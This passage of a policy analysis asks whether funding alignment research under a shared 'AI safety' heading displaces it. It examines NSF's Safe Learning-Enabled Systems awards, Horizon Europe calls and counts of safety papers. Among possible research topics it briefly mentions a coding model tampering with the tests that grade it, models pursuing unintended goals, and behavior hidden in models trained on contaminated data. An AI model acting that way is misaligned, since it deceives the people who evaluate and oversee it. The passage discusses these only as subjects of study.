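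- **Different people do them.** Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an employer divides many tasks between two otherwise identical workers who put in different amounts of effort, one should get all the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other all the easiest. The employer can then pay strongly for results on the easy tasks without drawing effort away from the hard ones.

The division of tasks is the part of the model most relevant to a shared heading. A funder could keep one heading but run separate competitions under it, with strict targets for reliability and looser reporting for alignment. In this model, the heading does harm only if the funder judges both by the same standard.

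Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from business. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchise owners kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus. These patterns fit the model, but they do not show how scientists respond to grants. A grant is closer to a fixed salary than to a bonus, since the money usually arrives before the results. The incentive comes later, through renewals, publications and promotions. The model therefore predicts a shift toward reliability where those rewards depend on measurable results, and little shift where senior colleagues judge the work as a whole.

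### How a neutral rule can change what gets funded

A funder can also shift money toward reliability, even if no researcher changes topic, by setting an entry requirement that reliability proposals meet more often than others. The following example uses invented numbers.

A program receives 100 proposals, 80 on reliability and 20 on alignment. Its rules require each to state a precise, testable guarantee. Half the reliability proposals can do this, for example by promising an error rate below 1% in rain. Only a fifth of the alignment proposals can, because alignment has no agreed pass mark.

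| | Reliability | Alignment | Alignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals received | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Proposals that meet the requirement | 40 | 4 | about 9% |

If the program has money for 22 awards and chooses at random from the 44 remaining proposals, it will fund about 20 reliability projects and two alignment projects. Alignment's share falls by more than half, even though no reviewer prefers reliability and the rule doesn't mention either subject. The US National Science Foundation's safe-AI program is a real case in which to look for this effect.

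The loss could grow over time. Alignment began with one proposal for every four on reliability and ended with one award for every ten. If researchers notice this and next year's applications follow the same proportions as this year's awards, the same rule will leave one alignment award for every 25 on reliability, or about 4%.

Applicants might also adapt by rewriting an alignment proposal around a narrower question that has a testable answer. Alignment's share of the awards would then not fall in the program's statistics, but the researchers would be doing different work, and an analyst who counted titles would miss the change.

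The example does not show that the rule is bad. Some of the 16 rejected alignment proposals may have been vague because the applicants had no workable plan, and the rule also removed 40 reliability proposals. A fall in alignment's share of the funding also does not prove that other work displaced it. If the government agreed to pay for the program only because it promised testable results, the alternative may have been no program, with no alignment projects funded instead of two.

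A funder's preference for familiar work could produce the same pattern without any rule about guarantees. *Selling science* (2015) examined nanotechnology grants that the National Science Foundation awarded between 1976 and 2005. It tested whether the most money goes to work that balances conformity with novelty and breadth with focus, and the results suggested that this balance matters. Alignment proposals in an unfamiliar style might do badly with such a funder even if they contained a precise guarantee.

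### How a broad label can bring in new money

Nanotechnology is also the best-studied case of a broad label attracting money. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) uses "umbrella term" for a name that links many research areas to a public goal. Scientists use the name to offer a package of research, officials use it to justify a budget, and it becomes established when both groups find it useful.

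Before 2000, many scientists who worked at the molecular scale called their field materials science or chemistry. Then President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal research program. Other governments compared their spending with America's and argued that they must not fall behind. Research centers added "nanotechnology" to their names. Publishers had launched 18 journals on the subject by 1998 and 165 by 2010.

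Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced the American side of this history through interviews, congressional hearings, newsletters and press reports. They report that public funding for nanotechnology rose tenfold between 2000 and 2005 in both the United States and the European Union. A science lobbyist told them that the nanotechnology label was a way to get Congress excited about physics, chemistry and engineering, whose funding had stagnated while the biomedical research budget was on course to double in five years. A physicist liked the label's vagueness, calling it "so broad that failure is not an option".

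If the lobbyist was right, physicists and chemists received money they would not have received under the names of their own disciplines. Similarly, a legislature that would never vote to fund research on machines with the wrong goals might vote to fund "safe AI", and some of that money might reach alignment research.

But some of the growth came from renaming. The engineer Eric Drexler had popularized the word "nanotechnology" in 1986 for a specific, speculative program to build machines that would make things molecule by molecule and copy themselves. In *nano a gigantic label* (2003), he complained that work scientists had done for decades was "now being relabeled nanotechnology". Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with him to promote the idea, had complained in 1998 of "wannabes looking for funding". Both had a stake in the original meaning, but Granqvist and Laurila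 also found that scientists had brought existing research under the new name. The tenfold increase is therefore an upper limit on the new research, and the true figure can't be worked out from the total.

Scientists borrowed Drexler's optimistic language while lobbying for the initiative, but distanced themselves from him after 2000, when his warnings about runaway machines threatened public support. Although his group had made the label popular, it received no government money. This is ambiguous evidence of displacement, because leading chemists also argued that his machines were physically impossible, which would have been a reason to refuse him under any heading. He also had no federal program to lose. Alignment began from a stronger position, because the US research plan of 2016 listed it by name.

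It is not unusual for a field to move away from its founders' goal. Grodal and O'Mahony (2017), in *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?*, observe that many efforts to unite different communities around an ambitious aim fall short of it. An analyst who found that a safe-AI program had drifted toward modest projects would therefore still have to show that the shared label caused the drift.

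The effect of a label can also change over time. Rip and Voß describe an early period of rather indiscriminate funding, when scientists could follow their own interests, and later pressure from politicians for useful results. In the Netherlands, a publicly funded nanotechnology consortium that ran from 2003 to 2010 presented its work as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to connect much of its research to energy, water, health and food. It also faced political pressure to spend 15% of its budget on research related to the risks of nanotechnology. This shows how a less popular subject can benefit from a broad heading, provided someone reserves a share of the money for it.

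### Telling the three explanations apart

Displacement, additional money and relabeling can all produce the same published budget. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government spends $10 million a year on making AI safe, including $2 million on alignment. After it adopts a shared heading, total spending rises to $20 million, and officials report $3 million for alignment. Alignment's share has fallen from 20% to 15%, but its reported funding has risen by half.

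| Explanation | Alignment money without the shared heading | Reported under the heading | Found by checking each project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional money | $2 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Displacement | $5 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Relabeling | $2 million | $3 million | $2 million |

In the displacement case, a second agency dropped its plan to spend another $3 million on alignment because it thought the new heading covered the subject. In the relabeling case, researchers added a paragraph about alignment to $1 million of reliability work they would have done anyway. Real programs may combine all three cases.

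Showing that a shared heading redirected money requires a baseline of what each problem received before the heading existed. Searching old grants for the new terms won't give a reliable baseline, because earlier work may have been described in other words. Histories now describe the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics, shared by the inventors of the scanning tunneling microscope, as a landmark of nanotechnology, but neither the prize announcement nor the winners' speech used that word. A search for it would miss their work and overstate later growth. Someone measuring alignment funding before 2015 would likewise have to read what projects did, whatever they called it.

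An analyst also needs to know what other funders would have done. Budget papers can show whether a legislature added money for a program or took it from an existing one. Applicants' later funding can help show whether the program did little harm to rejected alignment researchers, because they soon found money elsewhere, or little good to successful ones, because they already had other offers. *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a post on the nanotechnology blog Soft Machines, considers what would happen if the label went out of fashion and all its funding dried up. The blogger's first reaction was that nothing would change, because scientists would just relabel their work again. If that is true of a field, its label has changed how scientists describe their work more than what they study.

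Finally, someone has to classify the projects by the same rules before and after the change. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, did some of this classification for nanotechnology. According to GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012), agencies reported that spending on health, safety and environmental research rose from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010. But for 18% of the 2010 projects the auditors reviewed, it was unclear whether they were primarily about those risks. The agencies also did not always report comparable data, partly because they had no detailed guidance on what to count.

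If the doubtful projects were of average size, removing them would lower the 2010 figure to about $74 million, still almost double the 2006 figure. Most of the reported increase would remain, and even more would if the 2006 figure also included doubtful projects. The published findings do not include a similar check for 2006, so the true increase is uncertain. AI safety would be harder to audit this way because its categories overlap more, and auditors would need a fixed rule for borderline work such as adversarial robustness.

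Alignment research is difficult and might have attracted little money under any heading, so even a good audit could overstate the heading's effect. The most useful comparison is with funders that give alignment its own heading and budget. If they fund much more of it than similar funders with a shared heading, it is more likely that the shared heading diverted money from alignment. If they also struggle to find alignment projects they are willing to support, the shared heading is probably not the main cause of the low funding.

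## What the US National Science Foundation's safe-AI program paid for

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds university research, announced a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. A learning-enabled system is one with machine-learning components, such as a self-driving car. A philanthropy concerned with advanced AI paid for part of the program, so one can compare what the philanthropy funded there with what it might have funded elsewhere. This makes the program the closest there is to a direct test of whether grouping alignment with reliability and security as "AI safety" moves money away from alignment.

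NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million over two fiscal years. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and "synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over four. NSF planned to fund up to five foundation projects and four synergy projects a year. Funding all nine at the maximum would cost $10 million.

NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program and filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. Its description of the grant mentions no further payment. The call gives a combined total of $20 million for all the partners, so if that includes the $5 million, taxpayers paid the other $15 million.

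The philanthropies gave up control over how NSF spent the money. They could observe the review and read the proposals and unsigned reviews, but NSF ran it and chose the winners. The philanthropies' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

### What applicants had to promise

NSF included alignment failures in its list of undesirable behaviors. The list begins with "overt blunders", such as crashes and wrong predictions, and then adds "silent failures", such as reporting unjustified confidence on unfamiliar data and "competently achieving unintended objectives". The last example covers both goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization. NSF treated it as a fault that developers must already rule out, whereas the White House's research plan of the same year listed specification gaming among long-term risks.

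Two other passages allowed alignment research. NSF wrote that safety may sometimes require reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find unexpected behavior that external testing would miss. It also accepted work on general-purpose models that others later adapt to many uses, which would include large language models.

The rules for writing a proposal were less accommodating. NSF returned any proposal without review if it lacked one of four sections:

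- **Components:** the learning parts of the system, and why they suit it.
- **Rationale:** a plain-language account of what "end-to-end" safety means for the system, in mathematical or empirical terms, and why it matters.
- **Safety plan:** the conditions under which the safety properties hold, and a technique for measuring how far the system has them.
- **Validation:** a plan to show, through simulation, prototypes and real systems, that the technique works.

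Some alignment projects could meet these rules. For example, a researcher studying whether a coding model has learned to tamper with the tests that grade it could define safety as leaving the tests alone in 99.9% of a stated set of tasks. She could then build a tool that looks for signs of tampering inside the model, and check its results against the model's behavior. A project to discover unknown goals that a model has learned would fit NSF's passage about unexpected behavior better, but its rationale would be hard to write because the researcher would have no property to state yet.

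NSF accepted empirical definitions of safety without requiring mathematical proof, and acknowledged that verifying a system for every possible input may be impossible. The rules therefore kept out exploratory alignment research more than alignment research in general. NSF's examples of safety may have discouraged applicants further. All of them concerned reliability: robustness, reliability amid uncertainty, resilience to rare extreme events, safe generalization to new settings, and reliability under human error. NSF wrote that the list was not complete.

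NSF excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", so the program grouped only reliability and value alignment. This makes the test cleaner in one respect, because alignment could lose money only to reliability. In the national research plans, alignment lost space to security at least as much as to reliability.

### The first 11 awards

Later in 2023, NSF announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million, slightly more than it had planned for the first year, and published a short summary of each. One can sort the projects into reliability, alignment, both or neither, based on the work the researchers describe rather than the benefits they hope for. A reliability project tries to make a system meet a stated requirement in uncertain conditions. An alignment project tries to find out or change what goal a system pursues, or to check that the stated objective is what people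 want.

| Universities | Planned work | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detect data unlike the training data | Reliability |
| Princeton | Monitor robots and cars, and intervene when necessary | Reliability |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Keep power systems safe during rare events | Reliability |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Give safety guarantees for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Reliability |
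| Pennsylvania | Build a reinforcement learning framework with precise guarantees | Reliability |
| Harvard | Develop checks and fail-safes for generative AI | Both (doubtful) |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Help autonomous systems adapt to unexpected changes and obstacles | Reliability |
| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Link a system's design to safety monitoring in use | Reliability |
| Virginia | Stress-test self-driving software with rare scenarios | Reliability |
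| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Assess the safety of autonomous systems | Reliability |
| UCLA, Illinois | Verify and enforce constraints on AI that generates sequences | Reliability (doubtful) |

By this rule, ten projects count as reliability, one counts as both reliability and alignment, and none counts as alignment alone or as neither. The Harvard project, *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, is meant to provide assurances that AI systems will not stray from their "intended behavior". The project is reliability if that phrase means the behavior in a specification, but at least partly alignment if it means what people want. The fail-safes do not show which meaning is right, because they could contain a system with a bad goal without anyone identifying the goal.

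The UCLA and Illinois team hopes to "align AI systems with human values and societal norms", but lists this as an expected benefit, along with less discrimination and more public trust. The team plans to assess whether AI programs behave safely in various scenarios and to provide assurance that they will. A looser rule would count this project as both. Searching the summaries for "align" would find only this project and miss Harvard's.

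The other nine are easier to classify, and fuller descriptions of some of them confirm the summaries. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes how Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania plan to prepare a four-legged robot for search and rescue. Before deployment, they will train it on problems they can predict, for example by varying its surroundings at random. After deployment, it should recognize situations outside its training and collect data on them for the next round of design. A robot that slips on oil gives them more useful data than one that walks safely across a flat floor. Matni and Pappas are trying to make the robot better at a task they have chosen and do not investigate what goal it has learned.

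The Nebraska and Augusta project also starts from requirements that people have written. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* defines safety as meeting those requirements, so that accidental failures do not cause hazards such as collisions. According to the full abstract on the grants website FindGrants, the team will create a formal language for stating requirements, write software to check whether a system meets them, and test both on small-scale self-driving cars. If a requirement is wrong, as with the robot vacuum cleaner, the software will not detect the mistake.

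At Wisconsin, Sharon Li and Jerry Zhu work directly on one of NSF's two silent failures, unjustified confidence on unfamiliar data. Their *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (2025) gives the example of a driving model that labels an unfamiliar object a billboard with 95% confidence and judges it safe to keep driving. None of the 11 summaries describes a plan to study the other silent failure, a system that competently achieves an unintended objective.

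### The second round

Proposals for the second round were due in January 2024. If NSF spent the planned $20 million, it had $9.1 million left for these awards. Two projects from this round began that October, and a third probably belongs with them. They give some idea of what NSF chose, but it expected to make about nine awards, so three are too few to represent the round.

*Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, on the research website CPS-VO, describes a Georgia Tech project that uses control theory and formal methods to keep autonomous systems safe in extreme conditions. Georgia Tech received $400,000 for it, according to the university's article *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. The abstract repeats NSF's sentence on the limits of testing with fixed data almost word for word, but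 leaves out the passage about inspecting a model's internal logic. Applicants often borrow a funder's language, so abstracts are weak evidence of how much a program changed what people study. The borrowing does not prove that the researchers would have done the same work anyway.

Tianyi Zhang at Purdue is developing ways to test, debug and repair the software of autonomous vehicles that come close to a collision, according to CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*. This project and Georgia Tech's are both reliability research.

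The program probably also funded a third project, at the University of Delaware. Peng, Shi and Yang do not name their funder in *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, but their title resembles the program's, and two Delaware researchers attended a workshop for its grant holders. They want a vehicle's model, hardware and operating system to tolerate one another's faults. The part of the project closer to alignment trains models to make correct predictions for the correct reasons, since a model that relies on the wrong feature of an image may fail when conditions change. Goal misgeneralization has a similar cause, but the researchers study how models recognize things, not the goals they learn.

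### Rejected or never submitted

The awards alone cannot show whether NSF's rules, such as a requirement for testable guarantees, filtered out alignment proposals. Showing that would require counting the proposals on each subject before and after review. NSF keeps reviews confidential, so outsiders do not know whether alignment researchers applied and were rejected or never applied.

The program probably drew few alignment applications. The first deadline came three months after the announcement. Only US universities and nonprofit research organizations could apply, which excluded researchers at AI companies. Engineers who already proved that controllers meet specifications could use their existing methods, while an alignment researcher might first have had to work out what to specify. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report from the grant holders' workshop, most of the program's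 investigators came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (machines that combine software with physical parts).

The philanthropies are better placed to find out, since they had access to the proposals and to summaries of the panels' discussions. If they counted the alignment proposals in each round and published the success rates, they could show whether too few people applied or the selection was biased, without identifying anyone.

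### When alignment would gain

Even if alignment received a small share of the program, it might still have gained, because the program was four times as large as Open Philanthropy's grant. Suppose the $5 million would otherwise all have gone to alignment, and none of the $15 million in public money would have. If *a* is alignment's share of the program, the change in alignment funding, in millions of dollars, is:

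20*a* − 5

Alignment is better off only if *a* is more than 25%. At 10%, it receives $2 million and loses $5 million, so it is $3 million worse off. At 40%, it receives $8 million and is $3 million better off.

The threshold depends on what the funders would have done without the program:

| Assumption | Share alignment needs to break even |
|---|---|
| All of the $5 million would have gone to alignment, and no public money | 25% |
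| Half of the $5 million would have gone to alignment, and no public money | 12.5% |
| All of the $5 million would have gone to alignment, and a tenth of the public money | 32.5% |
| The philanthropies paid $10 million of the $20 million, and all of it would have gone to alignment | 50% |

NSF's announcement gives the first round's total but not the size of each award, so alignment's share can only be estimated. If neither doubtful project counts as alignment, the share is zero. If both count in full and received average-sized awards, it is two elevenths, or about 18%. If both count in full and received the maximum of $1.5 million, it is $3 million out of $10.9 million, or about 28%. If these shares held for the whole $20 million, the result would be a loss of $5 million, a loss of about $1.4 million or a gain of about $0.5 million, respectively.

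Only the last estimate passes the 25% threshold, and it resolves every uncertainty in alignment's favor, including by counting work on ordinary constraints as alignment. The second round could have made up the difference, but it would have had to spend about 55% of its $9.1 million on alignment if the first round spent nothing on it, or about 33% if the first round spent two elevenths of its money. None of the three known or probable later projects would count toward either figure.

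The assumption about what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the money is harder to check. The focus area it named is broader than alignment, so the money might have gone to other work on advanced AI or stayed unspent until a later year. But Open Philanthropy did fund closely related academic research directly. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* records a two-year, $1 million grant, starting in January 2024, to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study how far language models internally represent the user and themselves as two separate agents. The NSF money could have paid for five grants of that size.

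The Harvard grant can also support the opposite conclusion, because Open Philanthropy made it after agreeing to support NSF and so still had money for such research. If Open Philanthropy was already funding every alignment project it thought good enough, the $5 million did not reduce its funding for alignment. Deciding between these possibilities would require knowing which proposals Open Philanthropy turned down at the time, and why.

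### What the program may have added

The break-even calculation counts only dollars spent on alignment, but a defender of the program could object that it also had other purposes. NSF added three public dollars for each philanthropic dollar and paid for safety research that companies might neglect. *Science of Safe AI* argues that the AI industry gives safety a lower priority because safety is hard to make money from.

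How much this matters to alignment depends on what the public money would otherwise have funded. Suppose the whole $20 million went to reliability research, and the $15 million of public money would otherwise have gone to research with no bearing on safety. The program then did at least as much for alignment as a direct grant of $5 million to alignment research if each dollar of reliability research helped alignment at least a quarter as much as a dollar of alignment research. But if NSF would have funded $15 million of similar reliability research anyway, the program added only $5 million, and each dollar would have to help alignment as much as a dollar of alignment research.

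The projects fit into a field that NSF already supported. CPS-VO lists the Purdue and Georgia Tech awards among ordinary NSF grants for cyber-physical systems, such as one for robots that map underground infrastructure. Some of the researchers could plausibly have found money from other NSF programs, but the listing does not show that they would have, or that NSF cut another program to pay for this one.

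A program can also bring new people into a field, and they may later move on to alignment. Li is the best example among the grant holders. Two of the Wisconsin project's three parts concern learning from the data a system meets in use, and the third concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Li and Zhu report that foundation models that handle both images and text also struggle with unfamiliar data. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy, has funded Li to develop formal confidence guarantees for language model output, and describes Li's team as trying to align foundation models with human needs and values.

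Li did move toward language models, but a confidence guarantee is still reliability work, because it helps users judge how far to trust an answer, not what goals the model has. It is also unclear how much NSF contributed to Li's move, since many machine-learning researchers turned to language models in these years without a grant from this program.

Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, organized the grant holders' workshop in February 2025 and also invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language models. The participants discussed interpretability, AI agents and models that reason at length, all of which matter to alignment research. But one of the four working groups covered attacks and defenses, the subject NSF had ruled out in 2023, and none covered the goals that systems pursue. The workshop's report presents interpretability partly as a way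 to defend language models against attackers.

The participants sorted definitions of safety into three groups, based on whether they concerned the states a system may enter, its adversaries, or the people who interact with it. A system with an unintended goal doesn't obviously fit any of these groups, and would fit only under the most abstract definitions they recorded, such as "avoiding harm". They came closest to the problem when they wrote that a model should count as unsafe if it makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. So as the community widened its agenda, it took up security more clearly than alignment.

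NSF has since archived its page on *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, along with the call. The call had limited the program to fiscal years 2023 and 2024 from the start, so the archiving is not evidence that the agency lost interest. *Science of Safe AI* recommends a new research program on AI safety that would bring together specialists in formal methods, machine-learning theory, foundation models and human interaction with AI.

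Much of the funded work is still under way. The Georgia Tech and Purdue grants run until September 2027, as does Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*, a $750,000 share of a first-round project. Researchers must give NSF a summary of their results within 120 days of a grant's end, and NSF publishes it. By early 2028 it should be possible to classify many of the projects by what the researchers did rather than what they proposed.

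## How much money went to each problem

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was a small program, and NSF pays for most AI research through other grants. Finding out whether alignment lost funding more widely would require yearly totals for reliability, security and alignment from each large funder, but neither the US government nor the European Commission reports its spending this way. Analysts have instead sorted grants and papers by topic, and whether alignment shows up in their results depends largely on the categories they chose.

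### NSF's computing grants

The most detailed estimate for a US agency comes from *Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank. It covers grants made by NSF's computing directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research, in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, before NSF announced its safe-AI program.

The analysts searched NSF's award database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" and found roughly 1,000 grants a year. They picked 100 at random from each year, read the 500 titles and abstracts, and discarded those that were not about AI. They sorted the rest by hand according to main purpose, adding a second or third purpose where a grant seemed to have one. Two categories covered making AI more capable and applying it in other fields. The other four, which together made up "trustworthy AI", were interpretability, robustness/safety, fairness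 and privacy.

Trustworthy AI received about 10% to 15% of the directorate's AI money each year, with no trend up or down. Counting grants for which it was only a secondary aim raises the figure to about 18% for the whole period. Robustness/safety received about 6% a year, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy grew quickly, from 0.1% to about 5% according to the analysts' summary, or from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022 according to their detailed findings.

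In both versions, privacy gained about five percentage points. If the total stayed level, the other three categories together must have lost about as much, yet the analysts saw no trend in any of them. The sample is probably too small to show where the loss occurred. If half of each year's abstracts were about AI, 6% of those AI abstracts would be three grants. Pooling all five years would give 15 grants out of 250, and the true share could still plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 10%. The funding estimates are even less certain, because a single large award can outweigh several small ones.

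This analysis has no separate category for alignment. The analysts put a grant under robustness/safety if it aimed to help systems cope with unfamiliar conditions or adversarial inputs, which combines reliability with part of security. That category also covered work on identifying risks and failure modes, so it might have included a project on reward hacking. But the same project could equally have been counted under interpretability if the researchers planned to look inside the model, or under capabilities if they presented it as a way to improve the model at its task. The published shares are compatible with alignment receiving almost nothing or a few percent.

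The broad label caused this gap. The analysts based their categories mainly on a definition of trustworthy AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The definition lists reliability, safety, security, transparency, interpretability, privacy and fairness, among other qualities, but not the pursuit of intended goals. The analysts therefore had no obvious reason to look for alignment.

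The same figures suggest that a program's name could have had only a limited effect. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that NSF spends nearly $800 million a year on AI research in total and around $20 million on programs devoted to trustworthy AI. If the computing directorate provided nearly all of the $800 million, trustworthy AI received roughly $80 million to $120 million a year. If it provided half, trustworthy AI received $40 million to $60 million. Either way, most of the money for trustworthy AI came through ordinary computing grants, whose applicants did not have to present their work as safety research.

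### Federal spending by strategy

Figures for the whole federal government are larger and less specific. According to NITRD, agencies spent $2.9 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2022 and $3.1 billion in 2023. NITRD says this accounting aligns with the strategies in the 2019 research plan, but its table divides the money by technical area, such as robotics or large-scale data, and has no figure for Strategy 4, on safety and security.

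NITRD does not separately report spending on cybersecurity problems unique to AI. It counts that spending under core AI research, as part of a $1.9 billion total. Its column for AI spending within cybersecurity research therefore excludes them. Agencies' spending in that column rose from $48 million in 2022 to $84 million in 2023, and they requested $94 million for 2025. NITRD's example of a cybersecurity problem unique to AI is the "ability to exploit flaws in an AI system's goals". This is the only reference to goals in its notes, and it describes a badly chosen goal as a weakness that an attacker might use.

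The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) does follow the strategies, but it marks each agency's participation with an X and gives no amounts. Eleven of the 21 agencies have an X for Strategy 4. They describe their work in 20 short entries, which one can sort by main subject:

| Main subject | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 6 | A system that warns landing aircraft of objects on the runway |
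| Security and privacy | 8 | A public challenge to detect models trained on contaminated data |
| General or mixed | 6 | A consortium to develop tools for measuring AI safety |
| Alignment | 0 | – |

Some of these assignments are debatable. The security entries include a military program that detects manipulated video, which protects people from AI-generated deception but does little to make an AI system safe. The contaminated-data challenge comes closest to alignment because its contestants look for hidden behavior in a model, but an attacker planted that behavior. The 2019 update listed no alignment program either. An agency may still have funded alignment inside a broader program, or in classified work that the report leaves out.

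### European research calls

The European Commission funds research through Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027 and invites proposals on specific topics. Three of these topics were mainly about trustworthy or robust AI.

| Year | Topic | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency | €36 million |
| 2023 | Efficient trustworthy AI | €35 million |
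| 2024 | Explainable and robust AI | €15 million |

The 2021 budget overstates what the Commission spent on reliability. Ideal-ist's *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*, a copy of the call with its results, shows that applicants had to concentrate on one of five areas: new learning methods, transparency, energy efficiency, AI on small devices, or AI that can anticipate its effects on complex societies. A team could therefore win "trustworthy AI" money for a model that used less electricity. The 2023 topic also combined trustworthiness with efficiency. *Destination 6*, a presentation by the Greek research information center EKT, gives the topic's subtitle as "making the best of data".

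The Commission first planned to spend €30 million on the 2024 topic. In October 2023, it announced that it intended to cancel the topic and was considering new ones on generative AI, according to Ideal-ist's *Explainable and Robust AI*. The replacement opened in April 2024 with €15 million. A companion topic had €50 million for larger AI models with more capabilities, according to DevelopmentAid's *Advancing Large AI Models*. Because the Commission canceled and reopened several topics at once, nobody can trace where the other €15 million went. But if robustness and explainability lost money, it most likely went to capabilities research, which isn't labeled as safety.

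Ideal-ist reports that 131 proposals competed for the remaining money under the 2024 topic. Evaluators rated 92 of them good enough to fund, and the applicants behind those 92 requested €673 million in total, about 45 times the budget. The Commission selected three, each with the full 15 points.

Under these conditions, a small scoring disadvantage would be enough to exclude a subject. The Commission expected every team to demonstrate progress with quantitative indicators and benchmarks, which are easier to devise for robustness than for alignment. The word "aligned" appears once in the official text on CORDIS, the EU's research database, where it describes AI consistent with European rights and obligations. A team that wanted to look for unintended goals inside a model could still have applied under explainability, but one cannot tell whether any did without a list of the rejected proposals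 by subject.

More recent totals are even harder to use. A group of calls announced in January 2026 offers €221.8 million, but that sum covers robotics, quantum technologies, photonics and virtual worlds as well as trustworthy AI services (ERA Portal Austria, 2026).

### Published research

Papers are a less direct measure of spending than grants, because a paper can cost a few thousand dollars or several million. But researchers have categorized far more papers than grants, and some of those researchers used categories close to alignment.

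Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a database at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that groups papers by which others they cite. They searched for groups in which safety terms were common, then read samples to estimate how many of the papers were relevant. Eight groups passed, with 15,197 papers in all. Multiplying the size of each group by its estimated relevance gives these totals:

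| Topic | Papers in the groups | Relevant papers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | 2,500 to 2,900 |

The estimate for reward learning, in which a system infers its objective from people's behavior or feedback, is a range because the study gives two relevance figures for some of the groups. Reward learning is the closest of the three to alignment, but Toner and Acharya found it an awkward fit with AI safety. Much of the work came from robotics, where researchers wanted machines that respond better to individual users. A count of only the papers motivated by concern about misspecified goals would be smaller.

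Robustness is also an imperfect measure of reliability. About three quarters of the relevant robustness papers belong to one group that deals almost exclusively with adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause failure). Lin and colleagues would count this work as security research. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems.

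*Still a drop in the bucket*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), later used a wider definition and so counted many more articles, about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew by 312% over the period but remained around 2% of all AI research. ETO staff labeled a sample of articles by hand and trained a classifier to imitate their judgments.

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* puts robustness, explainability, bias, reward specification and alignment into a single class, so ETO can report how fast the class grew but not which part of it grew. Its rules may also undercount alignment, because they exclude research agendas and make it harder for an article to qualify if it mainly reframes a problem or poses questions for future work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might be excluded for those reasons. But the rules also count against papers that rely heavily on benchmark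 gains, which probably removes some reliability research. Newer figures in ETO's *AI safety* run to 2024 and break the articles down by country and organization, but not by topic.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which appeared in 2026, is the only one of these counts to separate alignment from reliability. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The four classes were safety of advanced systems, including misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class grew from nine papers in 2019 (0.3% of that year's total) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though one of the three conferences had not yet taken place that year.

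Not all of the safety class is alignment research. The compilers divided its 2,328 papers into 17 topics, which one can combine as follows:

| Combined topics | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness, red-teaming (staged attacks on a model), safeguards, biological risks | 786 | 34% |
| Alignment training, oversight, deception, control and related theory | 696 | 30% |
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
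| Everything else | 189 | 8% |

Even a count of papers that excludes reliability combines alignment with security, which has slightly more papers. "Alignment training" accounts for 457 of the 696 alignment papers, and some of these training methods also make commercial chatbots more useful. The compilers could not reliably judge how relevant each paper was to the most serious risks. They also left out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much alignment research appears.

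Most of the growth in safety papers came from researchers with no visible connection to organizations or funders that specialize in AI safety. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a connection, compared with 150 of the 954 that the compilers could check in 2026. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of these connections, which is too few to explain the drop in share. However, many of the unconnected researchers may have been working on attacks and safeguards.

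### Money given for alignment by name

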